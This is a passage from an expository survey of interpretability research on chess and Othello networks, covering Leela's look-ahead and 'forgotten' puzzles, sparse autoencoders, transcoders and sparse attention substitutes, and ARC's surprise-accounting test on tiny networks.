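where U and V are learned matrices. This is the form in which an attention head compares two squares. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

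These experiments are good evidence that, on the selected puzzles, Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only unusually complex positions and did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. They also do not describe exactly how the network looks ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) investigates that question using readable substitutes for the network's components.

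The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of the first move in most kinds of puzzle. Probes read the seventh move with low accuracy, though more accurately than probes on a random network, and Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about this point.

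The effect of patching a head depended heavily on which moves in the puzzle shared a destination square. Cruz labelled puzzles by this pattern. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves somewhere else. L12H12 had its largest effect on these puzzles. Patching individual heads had little effect when the opponent's reply went to a different square from the player's first move.

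The same pattern mattered later in a line. The fifth move's destination had a strong effect in puzzles labelled "11223", where the player makes a second sacrifice on the third move. It had hardly any effect in "11233" puzzles, where the fifth move goes to the square the opponent has just moved to. L12H12 seems to respond to a sacrifice and its follow-up wherever they come in the line, which looks more like a reusable operation than a separate rule for each depth. But the operation is for a particular kind of tactic, and another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that did not end in checkmate.

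The role of the opponent's moves is harder to explain. Probes could read these moves from the activations, but patching their destination squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the destinations of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues had found the same thing, and suggested that the replies in their puzzles might be too obvious. They also pointed out that if patching hides the opponent's best defence, the player's first move looks no worse.

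To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of around half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that the later moves in both lines influence the output, but the network may not compare them. Probabilities add up to 100%, so weakening the support for one move raises the other's probability even if the network computes the two lines separately.

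Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to recognise a certain mating pattern might also store information about the rook on h4, and patching h4 would disrupt that network in the same way. Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly changed rules. If its look-ahead still worked, that would be hard to explain by patterns learned from ordinary games.

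### Right moves that disappear in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, while Sandmann and colleagues read a move from every layer to see what happens when it fails. For Othello-GPT, researchers could apply the final map to the activations after an earlier layer. But Leela rescales its residual stream after each attention and MLP step, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescaling steps, set the outputs of the later heads and MLPs to zero, and then applied the policy output.

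The moves they obtained were good enough to play whole games. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament between the layers.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle that it solves, the player sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn captures it, and the player gives checkmate on h6. Before the first layer, the network favours queen moves. The early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours checks and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. Only the final output favours the knight sacrifice.

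In other puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 by applying Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria but keeping forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also required the full network to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% once the right first move had been played.

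In 87.3% of these puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice. The right first move was usually a check or a capture (many were both), but in 68.3% of cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. But when the researchers ran the network on the position after each move, its value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move in 97.0% of puzzles.

A layer might rank the right move first by luck or because it generally favours checks and captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The results resembled those for solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle and later layers. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the same single attention weight in L12H12 lowered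 the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

### A checkmate that Leela does not play

In one forgotten puzzle, the player to move can force checkmate on their second move. An intermediate layer ranks the correct first move highest, but the final output gives it a probability of only 5.8%.

Sandmann and colleagues then cut the attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the mating move's destination to the first move's destination. The probability of the right first move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was therefore using information about the mating move, which raised the probability of the right first move but not enough to make it the network's top choice.

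Look-ahead can greatly change a network's move probabilities without changing the move it plays. In an invented example, look-ahead adds 3 to the logit of a sacrifice, a preference for safe play adds 4 to the logit of a quiet move, and the two moves are otherwise equal. The quiet move is then e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the sacrifice, compared with e⁴ ≈ 55 times without look-ahead, so the network plays the quiet move either way.

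### A preference for safe play

Most of the change seems to happen at the very end of the network. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still on top after the last layer's attention step, which leaves only its MLP. To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the formulas with which Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, scores features of a position such as king safety. For each layer they calculated the average change in a feature, weighted by the layer's move probabilities:

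preference = Σ (probability of move × change in the feature)

To use invented numbers, if a layer gives 80% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 20% to a move that reduces it by 50, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

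To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers pushed the activations in a direction that weakened one of these preferences. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. They got the best result by reducing the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13, using a push half as long as the average activation vector. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

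Random pushes did much less, so the direction matters. But the experiment doesn't show that a preference for safety caused 71.7% of the failures. The researchers also applied the push to a general set of 10,000 puzzles, of which Leela normally solves 88.6%. With the push, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. The gains included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 were puzzles no layer had solved, so there was no earlier answer to recover. The push probably makes Leela favour aggressive moves in general, which are often right in puzzles.

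Leela's training target does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. The policy learns to match a search rather than to solve puzzles, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. The policy would therefore have learned to favour the solutions if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and a preference that works in ordinary games carried over to them.

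Leaving out the last layer, which adds almost 600 Elo points, doesn't fix the problem. When the full engine searched with the policy from layer 13 instead of the final policy, it needed less search to solve forgotten puzzles but did worse on puzzles that Leela already solved.

### Containing an algorithm and following it

The edits to Othello-GPT's board representation didn't establish how much the rest of the network contributes to a move. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that other contributions can decide the move. The tests for look-ahead give similar results whether or not Leela plays the right move, so we can't predict its move from a positive result.

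The way Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles hid this difference. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because only then did they know which later moves to look for. In those puzzles, the move that look-ahead supports is always the move that Leela plays. Look-ahead may be only one of several influences that happen to favor the same move, but an observer might conclude that it decides the move.

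Sandmann and colleagues go further and describe the network as computing the correct solution and then overriding it. This description fits some forgotten puzzles better than others. In puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, they cut the key attention weight in L12H12. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, look-ahead may have reached the output by other routes, or the move may have ranked first for simpler reasons, such as giving check. The evidence that look-ahead contributes to the right move is therefore stronger than the evidence that it alone made that move rank first.

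The causal tests covered only one network, although Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other versions of Leela too. They say they have not identified how the network implements its preference for safe play.

### One network at different skill levels

The components that matter for a move can change even when the weights and the position stay the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) showed this with Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves. Like Leela, Maia-3 treats each square as a token. It takes the players' ratings as input, whereas Karvonen's text-trained networks had to estimate skill from the moves.

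Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads, and raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each step, he switched off every head in turn and measured the change in a move's logit. He then calculated the average depth of the heads' effects:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. For positions where the fork was the top move at every rating, the average depth increased at all 18 steps. The total increase was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount across ratings. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest, and accounted for 30% of the total effect at the highest rating.

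Higher confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift toward deeper heads, because blunders shifted too, even as their probability fell. The shift doesn't seem to reflect longer look-ahead either. It was similar in size for puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves, and no larger for sacrifices than for the best alternative move in the same position.

Litman's results can't explain Leela's forgotten puzzles, because Maia-3 imitates people and Leela doesn't. But they do mean that a head may not be equally important at every skill setting. An account of how the influences on a move combine in a network like Maia-3 would therefore have to include the rating.

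### No rule for which influence wins

None of these studies provides a rule for predicting which move Leela will play in a new position when look-ahead and its learned preferences favour different ones. Knowing that the right move is a sacrifice isn't enough to predict the move. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones, but Leela solves so many more puzzles than it forgets that, based on the published percentages, it still solves roughly nine puzzles with a sacrifice for each one it forgets.

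Steering doesn't provide a rule for predicting the move either. It shows that a strong enough push can change the move, but not how strong the preference for safety is in a given position without the push. To build a predictive rule, researchers would need to measure how much look-ahead and the preference each support every move, and work out how the last layer combines them. The rule would then have to predict the move correctly in positions they had not used to devise it. It would also have to work in ordinary games, where the quiet move is often better.

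## Replacing a whole network with readable features

To predict which influence will determine a move, researchers would need a list of everything the network represents. Probes can't provide that list because they find only properties that someone has thought to label, as the failed linear probes for black and white discs showed, and a chess network may represent properties that have no name.

Neurons don't provide a ready-made list of the properties a network represents either, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This can happen through superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition works as long as only a few properties are present at a time. Many researchers therefore use dictionary learning, in which a second model learns a large set of directions, called features, from the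 network's activations alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each f says how active that feature is (never below zero), and b is a fixed offset. The standard version computes the activations with an encoder and adds up the directions with a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

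x̂ = W_d f + b

Training looks for weights that keep this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations x̂. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

This invented example has two activations and three features: "D4 is mine" with direction (1, 0), "D4 is yours" with direction (−1, 0), and "C3 is legal" with direction (0, 1). The encoder takes a weighted sum along each direction and subtracts 0.1. The input is x = (−2, 0.05), and b is zero.

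| Feature | Weighted sum | Minus 0.1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 is mine | −2 | −2.1 | 0 |
| D4 is yours | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C3 is legal | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The decoder returns 1.9 × (−1, 0) = (−1.9, 0). One feature describes the input almost correctly, but any information in the 0.05 is lost. In practice, researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the positions in which it is most active.

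### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but not what a layer does with them. A transcoder has the same shape, but it learns to imitate an MLP, so it takes the MLP's input x and produces an estimate ŷ of its output:

z = sparse(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The function "sparse" keeps only the largest values, or those above a threshold, and sets the rest to zero. In the example, the feature "D4 is yours" could have the output vector (0, 1). The transcoder would then turn (−2, 0.05) into (0, 1.9), converting information about who owns D4 into the information that C3 is legal. A researcher can use ŷ in place of the MLP's real output, which makes the transcoder a replacement model for that layer.

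### Checking a dictionary against the board

It is usually hard to judge a dictionary of features, because nobody knows which features a language model ought to contain. Board games make this easier, because the state of the board suggests some of the features to expect. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and over 500 on an eight-layer chess network, both on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They compared the features with a list of board properties, such as "my knight is on f3". The list has 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

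Their first measure, coverage, takes the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each property on the list and averages these scores.

The second measure, board reconstruction, scores the features together. The researchers used 1,000 games to find which properties each feature signals with at least 95% precision, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On 1,000 other games, they marked a property as present whenever any feature that signals it was on, then calculated the F1 score of the resulting board.

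| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These are the best scores for each method. The dictionaries recover most of the board without any labels, and the low scores for untrained networks show that the board information comes from the trained networks, not from the dictionary method. But probes do better on both measures, so the dictionaries miss some of the information in the activations.

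Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because many features respond to combinations of squares. Suppose four features each detect "D4 is yours" together with a different arrangement of neighbouring discs, and each arrangement occurs in a quarter of the positions where D4 is yours. Each feature is active only when D4 is yours but misses three quarters of those positions, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4, even though the four features together cover every case. The network may really work with such combinations, or they could be a product of the method, because the penalty on activity favours one feature for a common combination over several features for its parts.

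Few people would have thought to probe for some of the chess features. One detects a rook's threat to a queen anywhere on the board, and another detects moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their measures still depend on researchers' preconceptions, because a feature counts only if it matches a property the researchers listed.

Results also seem to depend heavily on the dictionary and on what counts as a match. Another 2024 report, cited by Cao and colleagues, is titled *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. Cao and colleagues tried eight kinds of sparse autoencoder on the practical task of spotting illegal moves without labels, using a score based on how far the activations shift between one move and the next. With the raw activations, the score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one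 about 68% of the time. The best autoencoder raised this to about 75%, but only some of the eight kinds improved on the raw activations.

### Tracing a feature back to its causes

A dictionary for one layer doesn't show where its features come from. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a way to trace them and applies it to a small six-layer Othello network. The researchers trained dictionaries on the token vectors and on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. The residual stream is the sum of these vectors, so any later component reads a sum of known features.

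For attention, this makes the accounting simple. Let a lower-level feature at an earlier move have activation c and direction d. Through one head, it contributes

A × (c d · V · O · e)

to an attention feature at the current move, where A is the head's attention weight, V and O are its two fixed matrices, and e holds the encoder weights of the attention feature. Adding this up over heads, moves and features gives the attention feature's total input, apart from a constant and some approximation error. The attention weight comes from comparing two positions, so the researchers split the score behind it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

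MLPs are harder because they aren't linear. Their activation function multiplies a neuron's input by a gate that depends on that same input, and the method holds the gate fixed. Suppose that feature P adds 2 to a neuron's input and feature Q subtracts 1. The total is 1, the gate is 0.84, and the neuron's output is 0.84. The method credits P with 2 × 0.84 = 1.68 and Q with −0.84. But without P the input would be −1 and the output −0.16, so removing P changes the output by only 1.00. The contributions add up correctly, but they don't tell us what would happen if a feature were absent. (The numbers are invented.)

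In return, the method needs no edits to the activations. Edits can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and later layers may compensate for the edits. Editing every pair of components also takes many runs.

Some features represent the latest move in detail, such as "a disc on C1 that flips the disc to its right", and these are mostly in the first few layers. Features for the contents of single squares appear from the second layer's attention to the fifth layer's MLP. The paper claims that its dictionaries found every type of feature that probes had found, such as "features for board state". This doesn't mean that they found a feature for every square.

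### Substitutes that keep almost perfect legal play

Zhang trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on a six-layer network for 6 × 6 Othello whose top-scored moves are legal 99.62% of the time. Each layer had one transcoder to replace the MLP and one sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the residual stream. With any one of these twelve substitutes in place, accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%.

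Each dictionary had room for 8,192 features, but many never became active. To find out what the rest respond to, Zhang fitted decision trees to them, using about 700 facts about the board and the moves. The table shows the share of transcoder features whose tree predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was active (F1 above 0.99), and the average number of features active at a time.

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | Active at a time |
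|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 58.1% | 13.6 |
| 2 | 444 | 16.7% | 10.3 |
| 3 | 647 | 10.4% | 16.8 |
| 4 | 896 | 4.9% | 19.2 |
| 5 | 542 | 4.1% | 29.9 |
| 6 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 227.9 |

First-layer features are often as simple as "nobody has played on square 22 or 27". In the second layer, one feature detects endgames with at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. In the last layer, 71% of features still have trees with an F1 above 0.9, but Zhang considers most of these trees too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

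Unreadable features contribute to the network's accuracy. Zhang removed features until accuracy was about to drop below 99.5%, and the last layer still needed 800. Only two of those 800 had trees with an F1 above 0.99.

Zhang argues that because the substitutes barely affect accuracy, any unreadable features must reflect how the network represents the game, not a failure to train the dictionaries. This doesn't quite follow, because the training rewarded correct next-move predictions and few active features, but not a match with the MLP's actual output. A transcoder could therefore make the same predictions using features that the original MLP doesn't use. A feature can also look unreadable because the list of facts is incomplete, and Zhang gives this reason for the 13% to 20% of features that even a large collection of trees couldn't explain.

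Editing the features gave mixed results. In one position, a certain move would have been legal only if one opposing disc were absent. Switching off nine fifth-layer features for that disc raised the move's probability from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same edit in the third or fourth layer had almost no effect. At another point in the same game, switching off a second-layer feature raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%, so the feature had been making the prediction worse.

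### Sparse layers for all of Leela

Transcoders replace only MLPs, so they leave out the attention that connects Leela's squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trains sparse substitutes for both MLPs and attention. The Leela network it studies is larger than the version in the look-ahead experiments, with 15 layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide.

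The substitute for attention is called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. An ordinary head carries many numbers at once and may do several unrelated jobs. Lorsa uses thousands of very small heads, each of which carries a single number. The activation of one of them on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where w · xⱼ is the number it reads from square j, and Aᵢⱼ is its attention weight from i to j. Each term of the sum shows how much one square contributed, so researchers can see both where a feature is active and which pieces made it so.

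Each attention layer and each MLP has 16,384 features, with 30 active per square. To explain a move, the researchers switch off the active features one at a time and record the change in the move's probability. They keep the most influential features (200 in the example below) and draw a link wherever switching off an earlier feature changes a later one's activation by more than 10%. They call this diagram a reasoning pathway.

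One of these diagrams covers the look-ahead puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook's checkmate on h4. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer carries information from there to g6. This supports the earlier evidence that Leela uses the later move and adds some detail about what the network represents on h4.

The experimenters edit the original network, using features and directions taken from the substitutes. Leela's own heads and MLPs compute everything after each edit. The paper doesn't report how well Leela plays with all its layers replaced at once.

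### A checkmate at 28.8%

The paper's main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Black's king can't take the queen because White's bishop on d3 guards h7, and Black's rook on f7 can't take it because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. Leela gives the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for capturing on d7 with the queen.

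Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8 (counting from 0), carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. When the researchers cut the attention from h7 to d3 in all three, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they instead subtracted twice each feature's contribution, it fell to 0.7%. The first edit is the better guide to how much these features normally matter, because the second does more than remove the information. The researchers attribute the first edit's small effect to redundancy among similar features in several layers. The three features do write in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97.

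Another Lorsa feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. It is correctly active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, so that the activations represented h7 as defended. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and several later features for a queen attack on h7 switched off completely. This is the most convincing of the three results, because the researchers changed only one fact and the move became less likely, as it should if the rook could recapture.

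White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, but removing it from the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off, on g2, one first-layer feature that detects the player's own pawns raised it to 90.6%.

The researchers propose that because the pawn protects White's queen on h3, Leela treats the position as safe and looks less hard for a forced win. As evidence, they note that switching off the pawn feature weakens a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they pushed directly against the queen-exchange feature with twice its normal contribution, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points when they switched off the pawn feature. Pushing against the queen-exchange feature also made the capture on d7 more likely, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminated that move. Most of the pawn's effect must therefore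 come through routes the explanation leaves out. The match between 91.7% and 90.6% is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn, but it doesn't explain why the pawn matters so much.

### Different moves, mostly different features

The researchers also compared the features behind Leela's two most likely moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.

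| Positions | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| First move at least 80 points more likely than the second | 1.63% |
| At most 20 points between the two moves | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |

Features behind the same move also affected each other far more than features behind different moves did. The paper concludes that Leela evaluates candidate moves in parallel. That may be right, but the network's design would produce some of this separation anyway. Leela scores a move from the activations of its starting and destination squares, and in the last layers nearly all the influential features are on those two squares. Two moves between different squares must therefore depend on largely different activations by then. Low overlap also doesn't explain how the network chooses between the moves, as the checkmate example shows.

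### How much the features leave out

The substitutes reproduce each layer's output with an average error of up to 30% of its size, and they account for at least 60% of its variation. They do worst on attention in the middle layers. The part they miss may be unimportant, but it could be enough to decide between two moves as close as 35.8% and 28.8%. If every layer were replaced, each would also receive the errors of the layers before it.

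To check their descriptions of features, the researchers wrote a rule for each of 21 example features and tested it on real positions. They measured precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, how often the feature is active on squares that fit the rule.

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight is on this square | 100% | 100% |
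| Leela's preferred move ends on this square | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| An opposing rook defends this square along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate on this square | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Leela's preferred move starts on this square | 88.0% | 1.7% |

When the last feature is active on a square, a preferred move usually starts there, but the feature is inactive on more than 98% of the squares where preferred moves start. It must therefore depend on another condition that the description omits. The researchers suggest that dictionaries often split one human concept into many narrower features. That would explain the low recall, but until someone finds the narrower conditions, we can't use the description to predict when the feature will be active.

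Other features have no good description, especially those that are active almost everywhere. Language models could not label the features reliably. The dictionaries are still an improvement on neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently features and neurons responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons.

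Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3, their model of human play. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, and many corresponded to tactics such as forks and pins. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this partly avoids the problem of hand-picked examples, which can make a dictionary look more readable than it is. They call these results preliminary and didn't test the features by editing them.

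### Why readable parts may not add up to a procedure

Much of the readability comes from making the model bigger. Each of Zhang's transcoders has about

2 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 2.1 million

weights, while the usual approximation gives 12 × 6 × 128² ≈ 1.2 million for the entire network it helps to explain. Removing inactive features shrinks the transcoders considerably, but the last layer's still has 3,151 active features and about six times as many weights as the MLP it replaces.

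For Leela, the 30 dictionaries contain 16,384 × 30 = 491,520 features. Someone who needed one minute to understand each would take 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and would still have to learn how the features interact. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every position in a large collection. Each feature would have a clear meaning, and the model would reproduce the right moves for that collection, but it would be a lookup table that doesn't show how to handle a new position.

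The features in these studies are more general than an Othello neuron that checks one particular line. Leela uses the same weights for all 64 squares, so a single feature can mark squares that a rook defends anywhere on the board. This makes the feature much closer to a step in a procedure. But each diagram that connects the features explains only one move in one position. The researchers draw it after running the network, when they already know which features are active and where the attention went. Another position can activate different features and connect them differently.

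A procedure for replacing the network with readable features would have to specify in advance when each feature becomes active and how strongly it affects the others. For the rook feature, it would need the condition missing from the description with 23.8% recall. For the checkmate position, it would need a rule for how much a pawn on g2 should count against a mate on h7. Zhang similarly concludes that tracing a complete circuit for 6 × 6 Othello is currently impossible, because it requires readable features at every depth and fewer than 2% of last-layer features meet the strict standard.

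## What complete reverse-engineering means, and how large a network it has reached

Nobody has completely reverse-engineered Othello-GPT or Leela, but how far the existing explanations fall short depends on what "complete" means. Researchers use at least three criteria, and an explanation can meet one and fail another.

### Rebuild it, replace it or predict its accuracy

One criterion for complete reverse-engineering is being able to choose weights by hand that carry out the network's algorithm. Nanda admitted that he couldn't do this for Othello-GPT. Choosing weights exposes vague explanations, because every step has to work. But a working hand-built network only shows that the algorithm can do the task, and the trained network may do it another way.

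Another criterion is whether a replacement model keeps the network's performance, as decision trees largely did when they replaced many of Othello-GPT's neurons. This test ties the description to the trained network, because the network's remaining parts have to work with the replacement. But a replacement can produce the right output through a different computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. The replacement also needn't be readable, since an exact copy of the network would pass the test without explaining anything.

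The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a stricter test. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, collects trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and analyzes three of them. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from its weights. Running the network on examples doesn't count, because that shows how often it is right but not why. For a network that picks one of ten numbers, even "10%" counts as an estimate, though a bad one.

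ARC judges estimates in two ways. The more practical one asks whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as testing on random examples would for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, supplies a definition of full understanding:

surprise in the explanation + surprise left over ≤ bits of optimisation

A bit of surprise is a fact that had an even chance of being otherwise, such as a weight being positive instead of negative. The surprise left over is whatever the explanation leaves unexpected about the network's accuracy. The right-hand side measures how selectively training picked this network from all the possible ones. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than training could have produced, some of them probably have a common cause that the explanation missed.

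A long explanation can pass this test. If Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, training had to produce each rule separately, so an explanation that listed thousands of rules could pass.

### The test on ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC analyses receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second largest, which here is just the smaller one. It reads the numbers one at a time and has two neurons, whose values form the vector h:

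h₁ = ReLU(W_in x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(W_rec h₁ + W_in x₁)

scores = W_out h₂

The three sets of weights have 2, 4 and 4 entries, ten in all. The higher score is the network's answer.

A hand-built version shows how this can work. Its input weights are +1 and −1, so after the first number one neuron holds x₀ if it is positive and the other holds −x₀ if it is negative. The recurrent weights then combine these with the second number to give

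h₂ = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

This version is always right. For example, if x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 1, then h₂ is (0, 2), and the output weights turn this into scores of −2 for the first position and +2 for the second. The second position gets the higher score, which is correct because the second number is smaller.

The trained network follows the same plan with less exact weights. Since ReLU only switches neurons on and off, the second score minus the first always has the form

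a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with positive coefficients that differ between six regions of possible inputs. The difference should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. The line x₀ = x₁ matters in the other two, where the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree there to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the network's dividing line is tilted very slightly away from the correct one. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from zero, and the slivers between the two lines take up about 1 part in 2π × 2¹¹ of a full circle. That gives an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to do as well.

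The surprise adds up as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which gives an exactly equivalent network | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Deduce the six regions | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
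| Surprise left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC concludes that it fully understands this network. Its calculation of the left-hand side of the inequality is sound, but the right-hand side, the number of bits of optimisation that training used, is a judgement rather than a measurement. ARC argues that 40 is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The bits needed to store the weights set an upper limit, but at 32 bits per weight that limit is 320, too loose to settle whether ARC's conclusion holds.

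Checking the regions one by one also won't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The checks would soon contain far more surprise than the weights could hold.

### From 32 parameters to 432

A network in this family with d neurons and n input numbers has d + d² + nd parameters. The network with four neurons and three input numbers has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of separate checks, and produced an estimate about as efficient as random testing. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

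With 16 neurons and ten numbers, the parameter count rises to 432, and ARC's explanation breaks down. The network is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its neurons track the largest number so far. One holds roughly the maximum before the latest number, and the other holds how much the latest number raised it. A third neuron holds roughly the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one. Two more hold a similar difference, but with one recent number left out of the maximum. For the inputs 3, 7 and 5, leaving out each in turn gives maxima of 7, 5 and 7, so the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out.

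ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten such maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, better than the trained one. The hand-built network can't be a copy of the trained one, because it needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, although it appears to succeed by the criterion of rebuilding. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Eleven of the sixteen remain unexplained, most of them with dense connections, and the approximations for the other five introduce errors that the analysis doesn't track. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate that merely matched random testing on this network.

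Readers who tried the challenge made some progress in replies to the post. One found a formula that closely fit the activations of four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second largest and the time since the largest appeared, but considered this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another found that switching off almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and that the network became 100% accurate when every input except the two largest was set to zero. This reader then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the computation into a series of linear steps. When asked whether the analysis could yield an estimate of accuracy, the reader felt close, but the replies don't contain a finished estimate.

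### Modular addition: an algorithm, with some neurons left over

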